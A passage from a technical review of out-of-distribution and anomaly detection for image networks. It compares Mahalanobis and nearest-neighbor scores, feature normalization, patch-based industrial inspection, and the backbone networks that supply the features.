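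Müller and Hein compared the two versions on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks and five unfamiliar datasets. Normalization, which takes one line of code, cut the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and FPR95 fell for 41 of the networks. One ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together, went from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without that network, the average improvement would still be large, at about 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

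SwinV2-B improved much more than the average. Normalization lowered its FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same rate an older vision transformer had with the plain distance. Before normalization, SwinV2-B was far worse at detection than this older model, despite classifying more accurately (87.1% versus 84.5%). Much of that gap seems to have come from how the detector fit SwinV2-B's features rather than from missing information in them.

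Three networks got worse:

| Network | FPR95, original length | FPR95, unit length |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B16 augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L16 augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |

The two vision transformers share a training recipe called "augreg", a tuned mix of data augmentation and regularization. Their features already have similar lengths and are close to Gaussian, so normalization has little to correct and presumably discards some useful information. These properties depend on fine-tuning as well as pretraining. A related model, "augreg2", started from the same kind of pretrained network but used different fine-tuning settings, and normalization lowered its FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%.

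For the ResNet-50, however, normalization lowered FPR95 on the near datasets from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on the far ones from 32.2% to 43.0%. Whether normalization helps this network depends on whether the builder expects near or far inputs.

Normalizing features to unit length lowered the relative distance's average FPR95 over the 44 networks from 41.8% to 38.9%, but the ordinary distance with normalized features did better, at 34.9%. On NINCO the two normalized versions were almost equal, at 42.9% for the ordinary distance and 43.2% for the relative one. Combining normalization with the relative distance worked badly on the standard ResNets. For ResNet-101, normalizing raised the relative distance's FPR95 from 55.6% to 66.8%.

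### Choosing how far to equalize the lengths

Unit length removes all differences in length, which may be too much for some networks. Janiak and colleagues made the amount adjustable by dividing each feature by a power of its length:

z → z/‖z‖^β

The new length is ‖z‖^(1−β), so β = 0 changes nothing and β = 1 gives unit length. If two features have lengths of 10 and 40, the ratio of the longer to the shorter is 4 at β = 0, 2 at β = 0.5, and 1 at β = 1. A negative β increases this ratio, and a β above 1 makes the longer feature the shorter one. The best β varied widely between networks and between unfamiliar datasets.

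A builder doesn't have the unfamiliar data, so Janiak and colleagues choose β from familiar features alone. They use two properties of those features: how many directions the data spread along locally, and how concentrated each class is along its main directions. The procedure is:

1. Apply each β from a grid between −2 and 2 to held-out training features.
2. Estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality m, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. The estimate uses the distances from each feature to its 50 closest neighbors.
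3. Compute the within-class covariance, sort its eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and fit a straight line to their logarithms. The steepness of the line, |s|, measures how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next.
4. Multiply m by |s| and plot the product against β.
5. Choose the β inside the grid where the product is farthest from the average of its two end values. This is a peak for most networks and a trough for some.

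The rule has some theoretical support but is largely empirical. Across different networks with unchanged features, detection tended to be better when the product was lower, but within one network the rule usually picks the β with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not hold within one.

With ImageNet as the familiar dataset, FPR95 averaged over 12 networks and five unfamiliar datasets was 37.2% for the plain distance, 36.0% with features scaled to unit length and 35.3% with the chosen β. For the relative distance, it was 37.2%, 36.1% and 35.8%. In Janiak and colleagues' slides for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, the chosen β lowers the rate more for near inputs (from 59.0% at unit length to 57.8%) than for far ones (from 20.6% to 20.2%).

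Most of this small gain comes from two of the twelve networks, both vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Scaling features to unit length had made their results about three points worse, and the chosen β brought them back almost exactly to the level of the plain distance. On a third network, EVA02, the chosen β gave 39.5%, worse than the 38.2% at unit length. The rule is therefore mainly useful for avoiding normalization where it would do harm. All of the evidence is from ImageNet and image networks, so the rule may not carry over to text or medical scans.

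### Using the distances to all the classes

The scores so far keep only the smallest class distance and discard the rest. *MahaVar* also uses how much the distances vary between classes. A familiar input is usually close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, while an unfamiliar input tends to have no class that stands out so clearly. With features at unit length, the score is

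min over c of D_c² − α · Var_c(D_c²)

where Var_c is the variance over the classes and α is a small positive weight. Suppose there are four classes, and a familiar input has squared distances of 10, 50, 50 and 50, while an unfamiliar one has 10, 20, 20 and 30. The smallest distance is 10 for both, so the ordinary score can't tell them apart. The variances are 300 and 50. With α = 0.05, the scores become 10 − 15 = −5 for the familiar input and 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 for the unfamiliar one.

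The theoretical argument is based on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in classifier training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means become equally distant from one another. If there are C classes whose means are a distance K apart, an input exactly at one mean has a squared Euclidean distance of 0 to that class and K² to each of the others. The variance of these squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C². *MahaVar* proves that an unfamiliar input has a lower variance if the angle between its feature and every class mean is large enough. The proof therefore doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs whose features point toward a known class, which are some of the hardest to detect.

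Equally spaced means for C classes need at least C − 1 dimensions, or 999 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ImageNet results are consistent with this requirement. The AUROC gain over Mahalanobis++ was 1.19 points for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1.20 points for a Swin-B transformer with 1,024, but only 0.30 points for a ViT-B with 768.

The averages for the two methods were:

| Familiar data | AUROC, Mahalanobis++ | AUROC, MahaVar | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ | FPR95, MahaVar |
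|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (three networks) | 87.75% | 88.64% | 47.42% | 44.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.75% | 83.80% | 70.33% | 68.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.80% | 91.12% | 49.64% | 45.56% |

The variance is useful only as a supplement, since on its own it reached an AUROC of just 59.91% on ImageNet. The weight α also needs careful tuning. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the ResNet-50's AUROC on validation data from 92.75% to 89.30%.

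Choosing α is the weak point of the method. *MahaVar* tunes it on validation sets that include unfamiliar images, and for ImageNet these came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test datasets. This is milder than Lee and colleagues' separate tuning for every test set, but it still relies on unfamiliar images. *MahaVar* also tries a ratio-based version without α. On the ResNet-50, this version did slightly better than the tuned score, with an FPR95 of 39.96% instead of 41.27%, so it is worth testing on more networks.

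### What to inspect before choosing a version

A builder can learn a lot about which version of the Mahalanobis distance to use from the features of familiar inputs alone. *Mahalanobis++* describes three checks of the assumptions behind the distance.

The Gaussian model can be tested by plotting the lengths of each class's training features alongside the lengths of random vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians. If the real lengths spread much more widely than the simulated ones, the model is wrong about length. Plotting length against score for held-out familiar inputs shows whether this affects the detector.

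To make a quantile plot, we subtract the class mean from each feature, project the result onto a few directions, and divide by the standard deviation along each. We then sort the values and plot them against the corresponding quantiles of a standard normal distribution. Gaussian features give a straight diagonal line. If the ends bend away from it toward extreme values, the features have heavy tails.

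**Class variances.** For each class, compare its variance along a direction with the shared variance, and express the difference as a fraction of the shared variance. Square this fraction and average it over directions and classes. If S_c is the covariance of class c, the average over directions has the closed form

(2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²) / (d(d + 2)), with A = S^(−1/2)(S_c − S)S^(−1/2)

A value of 0.26 means that class variances typically differ from the shared one by about 51%, and 0.05 means about 22%. The calculation does not invert S_c, so it works even when a class has fewer examples than the features have dimensions. But with Gaussian features, sampling error alone adds about 2/n to the value for a class with n examples, which is negligible for 1,300 images and about 0.1 for 20.

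The third check is most informative when done both before and after normalization. Set beside the average FPR95 for the same networks, the published values are:

| Network | Class-variance deviation, original → unit length | FPR95, original → unit length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6% → 26.7% |
| ViT-B16 CLIP | 0.17 → 0.08 | 43.2% → 28.1% |
| ViT-B16 augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 54.2% → 38.2% |
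| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8% → 32.5% |
| EVA02-B14 | 0.21 → 0.14 | 25.5% → 21.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 25.0% → 21.0% |
| ViT-B16 miil | 0.12 → 0.09 | 47.1% → 30.4% |
| ViT-B16 augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7% → 28.3% |

The deviation before normalization is a poor predictor of how well the plain distance works. ConvNeXtV2-B has a high deviation and a low FPR95, while augreg2 has a low deviation and a high FPR95. The change in deviation after normalization is a better guide. Where normalization halved the deviation, FPR95 fell by about 15 points, and where it left the deviation unchanged, FPR95 rose. The "miil" network is an exception, since its deviation changed only modestly but its detection improved a lot.

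A sensible default is therefore to normalize features to unit length, and to keep the original features only if their lengths already vary little, the quantile plots are straight, and normalization does not reduce the class-variance deviation. The relative distance is worth trying if near inputs are the main concern and the network has not been fine-tuned on the familiar classes. If far inputs matter too, using both the relative and ordinary distances is safer than using the relative distance alone. A few black, single-color and random-noise images make a useful final test for any of these detectors, because they are easy to produce and a detector that accepts them is not ready for use.

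## Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples

A nearest-neighbor detector stores the training features themselves, rather than class means and a covariance matrix, and scores a new input by how far its feature lies from the closest ones. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) showed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that this works well for image classifiers, provided the features have unit length.

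### The procedure

1. Run every training input through the network, divide its feature by its length, and store the result.
2. Do the same with a new input to get its unit-length feature z.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every stored feature.
4. Take the k-th smallest distance, r_k, as the score.
5. Flag the input if r_k is above a threshold, usually one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

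The threshold should be set using inputs whose features are not stored, because every stored feature is its own nearest neighbor, at a distance of zero. Computing the score does not require class labels.

Between unit vectors u and v, the distance depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos θ

If the cosine similarity between an input and its k-th nearest neighbor is 0.95, the squared distance is 0.10 and the score is 0.32. If the similarity is 0.60, the squared distance is 0.80 and the score is 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the first input and flag the second. Ranking inputs by cosine similarity gives the same order in reverse.

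### Why the distance is also a density estimate

We can estimate a density by counting how many of n training points fall in a small region, dividing by n, and dividing again by the region's volume. The nearest-neighbor estimate fixes the count at k and lets the region grow until it contains that many points. The region is then a ball of radius r_k around z. Unit-length features with d components lie on the surface of a sphere, which has d − 1 dimensions, so the ball's volume is about c · r_k^(d−1) for some constant c. The estimate is

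p̂(z) = k / (n · c · r_k^(d−1))

Since k, n, c and d are the same for every input, a larger r_k means a lower estimated density. Ranking by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking by this density, and the same AUROC and FPR95.

The density values are much less useful than the ranking. With three-component features, the input at distance 0.32 has 8 times the estimated density of the one at 0.89. With 512 components, the ratio is about 10²³¹. Sun and colleagues cite a bound on the estimate's error that includes the term (k/n)^(1/(d−1)). For k = 50, n = 50,000 and d = 512, this term is 0.987, and halving it would take 2⁵¹¹ times as many training images. Real features vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the estimate may be more accurate than this term suggests, but the bound does not guarantee this.

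Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding r_k matches the best possible decision rule under the estimated density. The proof assumes that unfamiliar features are spread evenly over the region where familiar ones are rare. Near inputs, which cluster close to the familiar classes, don't fit that assumption.

### The 2022 experiments

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, Sun and colleagues reported these FPR95 values:

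| Unfamiliar data | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbor distance |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five datasets but did badly on the other two, so the nearest-neighbor distance was better on average. Training the network with a contrastive loss lowered the averages to 16.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 11.1% for nearest neighbors. On the near pair, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the same network gave 45.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 38.8% for nearest neighbors.

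On ImageNet, with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbor distance had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance and 56.5% for the softmax-based ODIN. Its small lead over ODIN came entirely from Textures, where it accepted 10.9% of the images and ODIN accepted 50.2%. ODIN did better on the other three datasets, which contain scenes, plants and animals. The nearest-neighbor distance had a clear overall lead only with contrastive training, when it averaged 38.5% and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 63.2%. Part of its advantage over the Mahalanobis distance may come from normalization, which Müller and Hein later found also helps the Mahalanobis distance on most networks.

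In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Bukhsh and Saeed (2022) applied the method to audio, using a network trained on coughs, sneezes and other vocal sounds. The method's average FPR95 was 43.9%, compared with 61.8% for the best of three alternatives based on the network's outputs or gradients. Bukhsh and Saeed point out that an operator can also listen to the training clips closest to a flagged one and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

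### Choosing k, normalizing and storing less

With k = 1, a single odd or mislabeled training image can make everything near it look familiar. A larger k guards against this, but if k exceeds the number of training images in a small group, the k-th neighbor lies outside the group and even the group's ordinary members get high scores. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the first k neighbors worked about as well as using only the k-th.

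Normalization mattered far more, lowering FPR95 by 61 points on the ImageNet network with contrastive training. This implies that without normalization, the detector accepted nearly every unfamiliar image. Familiar features on this network tended to be longer than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two familiar features of length 30 with a cosine of 0.95 are 9.5 apart. An unfamiliar feature of length 5 is only 8.1 from a training feature of length 10 when their cosine is 0.60, so the unfamiliar input gets the lower score.

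Storing every feature takes a lot of memory. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and their features fill 10.5 gigabytes at 2,048 numbers per feature and four bytes per number. The class means and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance take up only about 25 megabytes. An exact search also takes about 2.6 billion multiplications for each new feature, because it compares that feature with all the stored ones.

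A random sample of the training features is often enough. Storing 1% of the ImageNet features changed FPR95 only from 38.5% to 39.2% on the contrastive network, and from 54.7% to 54.3% on the ordinary one. The best k fell from 1,000 to 10. This follows from the density formula, because dividing both k and n by 100 leaves k/n unchanged, so the ball stays about the same size. The time per image fell from about 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for the plain softmax score. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) still lists memory as a limitation of nearest-neighbor scores. It halves the memory needed by storing two-byte numbers, and suggests approximate search, which finds close neighbors without checking every stored feature.

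### What it gains and loses compared with a Gaussian

A nearest-neighbor detector doesn't assume that the features of a class have any particular shape. If a class forms a ring, its mean lies in the empty middle, where a Gaussian gives the lowest anomaly score but the nearest-neighbor distance is correctly large. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian model every time, although with thousands of examples such a test also rejects the model over small, harmless deviations. A nearest-neighbor detector also has no covariance matrix to invert, so it avoids the numerical problems with low-variance directions.

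The drawback is that Euclidean distance gives every direction the same weight. Suppose familiar features have a standard deviation of 1 along each of 100 directions that don't help detection, and 0.2 along one direction that does. An unfamiliar input differs only by a shift of 1, or five standard deviations, along the useful direction. The shift adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, whose standard deviation for familiar inputs is about 14. It adds only 1 to the squared Euclidean distance between two features, whose standard deviation is about 28 because of the other 100 directions. The Mahalanobis distance therefore has a fair chance of detecting this input, while the nearest-neighbor distance has almost none.

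### Adding the two distances

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine both kinds of distance and compute them from different features. The nearest-neighbor part uses unit-length features from the layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis part uses the largest and smallest value entering each activation layer of the network, so a network with 20 such layers supplies 40 numbers. These extremes retain some of the information about magnitude that normalization removes. With the sign turned so that higher means more unfamiliar, the score is

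√d · log r_k − log p(v)

where v is the vector of extremes and p is a single Gaussian fitted to the training data without class labels. Rajasekaran and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of its covariance matrix to keep the inverse stable. Their AUROCs were:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Gaussian part alone | Nearest neighbors alone | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
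| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | Near | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | Far | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

Rajasekaran and colleagues present the method as accurate for both near and far inputs, but its gains on near inputs are small. For CIFAR-100, it does worse on near inputs than both nearest neighbors alone and ODIN, which scores 79.8%. On far inputs for CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 84.2% to 97.7% on SVHN, where the Gaussian part is excellent, but fell from 82.4% to 77.7% on handwritten digits, where it is poor.

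A plain sum doesn't give more weight to whichever part is more reliable. Rajasekaran and colleagues chose it to avoid arbitrary weights, but √d is already a weight. The logarithm of the nearest-neighbor density would multiply log r_k by d − 1, which is 511 for a feature with 512 components, while √d is about 23. They leave a data-driven way of combining the two parts to future work.

### Comparing patches in industrial inspection

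A scratch may cover so little of a photograph that it hardly changes the feature for the whole image, so inspection systems often compare small patches instead. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method, PatchCore, which needs only photographs of defect-free products as training examples.

PatchCore runs these photographs through a network pretrained on ImageNet and takes a feature for each patch from the middle layers, because the last layers have lost much of the local detail and are specialized for ImageNet's classes. It averages each patch feature with its neighbors in the image and stores the results in a memory bank. For a new photograph, it finds the nearest stored feature for every patch. The image's score is based on the largest of these distances, since one defective patch is enough to make a product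 defective. The patch distances also form a map of where the defect is.

The bank grows quickly. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports 784 patches per image and about 200,000 for a typical product with 200 to 300 training images. PatchCore keeps only a subset, which it builds by repeatedly adding the patch whose features are farthest from their nearest selected neighbor. If the features were one-dimensional, at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 5.1 and 10, and PatchCore started with 0, it would select 10 and then 5, leaving every original feature within 0.2 of a selected one. A random choice of three would miss the one at 10 half the time, and the detector would then flag a rare but normal pattern as a defect.

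PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 kinds of products and materials. An earlier method, PaDiM, fits a separate Gaussian at each image position, so it depends on products being aligned the same way. PatchCore compares each patch with stored patches from all positions, which makes it less sensitive to alignment, but it may miss a normal-looking part in the wrong place. As a compromise, *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) searches only stored patches from nearby positions.

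*AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of normal photographs to as few as one. It compares patch features from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, using cosine distance. The image's score is the average over the 1% of patches with the largest distances. For an image of 448 by 448 pixels, that is about ten of 1,024 patches, so one badly matched patch has less influence than in PatchCore. With a single normal image per product, AnomalyDINO raised the best AUROC on MVTec AD from 93.1% to 96.6%. The method also adds rotated copies of the reference image to the bank, which helps with screws lying at any angle but can hide a defect where a part is wrongly rotated.

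Adding reference images can make detection worse if some of them contain defects. *When More References Hurt* (2026) studies steel inspection with two verified images, which supply 12,800 patch features, and eight unverified ones, which supply another 51,200. If an unverified image contains a defect, its patches enter the bank, and similar defects then get a low score because they have a close neighbor. Averaging over several neighbors, as the human-in-the-loop system does with nine, limits the damage from a single bad entry but not from a group of them. Deliberate tampering is a separate danger. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) shows that small changes to the pixels can reverse the ranking of normal and defective patches.

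Memory banks are still widely used. *SuperADD* (2026), an entry in an industrial inspection challenge, builds them from several layers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) uses the covariance of the features to account for their variances and correlations, which plain Euclidean distance ignores. It also builds the bank without holding all the candidate patches in memory at once. *ProCon* (2026) reconstructs each patch from a weighted mix of stored patches instead of searching for its nearest neighbor, and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

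### Comparing patches in road scenes

Street scenes are harder than factory photographs because normal streets vary more. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) looked for unknown objects, such as animals on the road, using features from networks that label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. They stored 100,000 features from the training images and scored each location in a new image by the average distance from its feature to the three nearest stored ones.

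In tests by Galesso and colleagues, the performance of the nearest-neighbor score depended heavily on the network. They measured average precision, which summarizes, over all thresholds, what share of the flagged pixels belong to unknown objects. On the RoadAnomaly dataset, the nearest-neighbor score reached 27.8% with a ResNet-50, slightly below the 28.6% of a score computed from the logits. With a small vision transformer, it reached 79.5%, compared with 56.4% for the logit score. Adding the two scores raised average precision to 33.6% for the ResNet but only to 79.8% for the transformer.

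Each location needs its own search, so a large bank slows detection more than it does for whole images. Precision was still rising at a million stored features, but by then the search was unattractively slow. Once the bank was large enough, selecting features as PatchCore does was only slightly better than random sampling. The method remained weak on very small obstacles because the transformer computes one feature for a whole patch of pixels, and a small piece of lost cargo may fill only part of it.

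## Choosing the network that supplies the features

The same distance score can be nearly useless on one network and excellent on another. In Galesso and colleagues' road scenes, for example, the nearest-neighbor score worked far better with a small vision transformer than with a ResNet-50. Much of such differences comes from training, which determines which properties of an input the network keeps in its features.

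### What training preserves

A classifier's training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so it doesn't increase if a poodle on a beach and a terrier in a kitchen get identical features, because both are dogs. In the extreme case, known as feature collapse, even an airplane gets almost the same feature as a cat, and no distance can separate the two. But a classifier doesn't have to discard this much information. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's network, most of the signal useful for detection was in directions that the classifier hardly used.

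Self-supervised training uses no labels, so the network has to learn from the images themselves. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping, flipping and recoloring it, and trains the network to match each copy with its partner. For copy i with partner j, the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ exp(s_ik / τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity between two copies' output vectors, τ is a small constant, and the sum runs over every copy k in the batch except i itself. Suppose τ is 0.1, the partner has a similarity of 0.9, and the two copies of another image have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is then about 0.02. If one of those other copies also had a similarity of 0.9, the loss would be 0.69. Giving two different dogs the same feature is therefore costly, and the network has to retain enough detail to tell them apart.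 The exception is whatever the random alterations change. A network trained on recolored copies learns to ignore color, so its features may be a poor guide to inputs that are unusual only in color.

Raw pixels retain everything in an image but are a poor basis for distance, so features that retain more are not always better. Masked autoencoders learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, left these networks out of their tests because the last layer contains so much low-level detail that a linear classifier performs badly on it.

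### Classifiers and contrastive training

Classifiers are the baseline for the other options, and even accurate classifiers have difficulty with near inputs. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) reports results for a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet with 81.1% accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 66.1% of near images and 30.0% of far ones, and the nearest-neighbor distance accepted 70.5% and 31.9%. Both did better than the largest softmax probability, which accepted 81.9% and 51.7%.

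Around 2020, several groups tried to improve the features with contrastive training on the familiar data. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined a contrastive loss with the usual classification loss and fitted Gaussians to the resulting features. CSI (2020) also contrasts each image with strongly altered versions of itself, such as rotated ones, so that the network retains the differences between them. SSD (2021) uses no labels and applies the Mahalanobis distance to the contrastive features. Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, report that it reached an AUROC of 99.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

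Salhab and colleagues' own method keeps the label-free contrastive training but replaces the single Gaussian with clusters. They trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR for 300 epochs, which took almost nine hours on four GPUs. They then reduced the dimension of the features, linked each feature vector to its seven nearest neighbors, and divided the resulting graph into densely connected clusters, 13 for CIFAR-10 and 109 for CIFAR-100. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, and its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 99.9%.

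That is very little evidence for the clusters, since SSD had left only 0.4 points to gain on this far pair. The method also uses some label information. Salhab and colleagues preferred seven neighbors because this brought the number of groups closest to the true number of classes, which someone with unlabeled data might not know.

### Large pretrained transformers

Pretraining on a large image collection exposes a network to many more distinctions than contrastive training on CIFAR, which can only teach it about the kinds of images in CIFAR. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on the familiar classes, and scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance to the class means. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, AUROC rose from a previous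 best of about 85% to more than 96%.

Fort and colleagues argued that fine-tuning all the weights was important for near inputs. Ren and colleagues' results on the same two datasets support this. Without fine-tuning, the plain Mahalanobis distance did worse with features from their pretrained transformer than with features from a CIFAR-100 classifier trained from scratch. At the time, it was reasonable to conclude that a good detector needed both a large pretrained network and labels for fine-tuning it.

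### Image-text models

CLIP and its successors learn to match images with their captions. A detector can extract features with just the frozen image encoder, and *ReMaD* does this with three such models. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance gave modest results for such large models, with AUROCs of 64.0% to 73.9% for near unfamiliar images and 77.4% to 85.6% for far ones.

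The features were more useful on breast-cancer tissue, which looks very different from everyday photographs. The task has three classes: dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and background tissue. Matching the images to the class names was only 22% to 31% accurate, below the 33% expected from random guessing. The original CLIP still detected unfamiliar tissue images close to the familiar ones with an AUROC of 88.1% using Mahalanobis distance, compared with 60.0% using Euclidean distance. So the frozen features contained information that the model could not connect to the class names, and the choice of distance strongly affected how well the detector could use it.

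Training on captions may be why these models struggle with near images. The network can match an image to a caption such as "a dog on the grass" without retaining the details that distinguish one breed from another. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give this explanation for CLIP's weakness on fine-grained categories.

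### DINOv2 and DINOv3

DINOv2, a self-supervised model, learns to produce matching features for different views of an image and to predict the features of hidden patches. The second task encourages it to retain local detail. Using ImageNet as the familiar data, Zhao and colleagues compared frozen DINOv2 with a masked autoencoder, three image-text models and DINOv2's predecessor, all of about the same size. They scored the self-supervised models by nearest-neighbor distance and used whichever of four scores worked best for each image-text model.

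DINOv2 was clearly the best network, with an average FPR95 of 29.3% on four datasets of plants and animals, scenes, and textures. SigLIP, an image-text model newer than CLIP, averaged 54.2%. The gap was wider on NINCO and ImageNet-O, which contain harder images, with 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.2% for SigLIP. The 8.9% needs independent confirmation because it is surprisingly low. The 44 networks in *Mahalanobis++* averaged 42.9% on NINCO, even with normalized features. NegPrompt, a method built on CLIP that learns text descriptions of what the familiar classes are not, had a lower average than DINOv2 on the first four datasets, at 23.0%.

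A second test used 1,000 randomly chosen classes from OpenImages as the familiar data. When the unfamiliar images came from closely related classes, nearest neighbors with DINOv2 features had an FPR95 of 17.2%, compared with 29.9% for the best CLIP-based method and 33.2% for nearest neighbors with features from an ImageNet classifier. This makes it less likely that DINOv2's advantage is specific to ImageNet.

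Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested three sizes of frozen DINOv3. They fitted a single Gaussian to all the familiar features, without class labels, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
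| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet-200 / SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-200 / NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and SSB-hard is another near dataset. Near detection improved greatly with size, while far detection on SVHN became slightly worse. A single Gaussian had been almost useless for detecting CIFAR-10 inputs with Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier.

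Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the same features. On the two ImageNet-200 pairs, its average differed from the Gaussian's by 9.3 points with the small network, 3.7 with the base and 0.5 with the large. Moving from the small to the large network improved the Gaussian's average by 18 points. In this comparison, the choice of network mattered more than the choice of detector, but two detectors are too few to show that this holds in general.

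### When fine-tuning helps

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet. They first trained only a linear classification layer for three epochs and then trained the network for 40 epochs with the usual classification loss. They also developed a more elaborate procedure. The resulting FPR95 values were:

| Unfamiliar data | Frozen | Ordinary fine-tuning | Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
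| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 3.0% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| Places (scenes) | 42.8% | 43.3% | 24.3% |
| SUN (scenes) | 36.0% | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Textures | 35.3% | 28.0% | 18.6% |
| Average | 29.3% | 28.3% | 17.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised classification accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0% but seems to have done little for detection. Detection got worse on three of the four datasets, though by only half a point on the two scene datasets. Average AUROC fell slightly, from 92.4% to 92.2%, while average FPR95 improved because of a large gain on Textures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages the features' ability to generalize, but these results are weak evidence for that.

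Zhao and colleagues' own method shows that fine-tuning can still help a great deal. It divides the 1,000 classes into groups of similar classes and makes a copy of the network's last block for each group. Each copy, called an expert, learns to separate the classes in its group from one another and from everything else, and a small router chooses the expert for each image. Zhao and colleagues argue that each expert's task is simpler than separating all 1,000 classes at once. The experts alone lowered the average FPR95 to 22.6%.

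The rest of the improvement comes from training on blends of two images, with milder blending for classes that the network already recognizes well. Blending made the feature vectors longer during fine-tuning. It lowered FPR95 to 23.9% when a penalty limited this growth, but raised it to 30.4% without the penalty. Zhao and colleagues compared these design choices on the same four datasets they used for the final result, so some of the gain may come from tuning to those datasets.

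Several differences could explain why fine-tuning helped so much in 2021 but so little here. The earlier networks started from features that separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 poorly, so they had much more room to improve. CIFAR's tiny pictures, once enlarged, also look unlike the photographs used in pretraining, and fine-tuning can adapt the network to them. ImageNet photographs probably need less adaptation. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many classes as ImageNet. The 2021 tests used near inputs, while the four datasets above contain mostly far ones. No experiment varies these factors one at a time.

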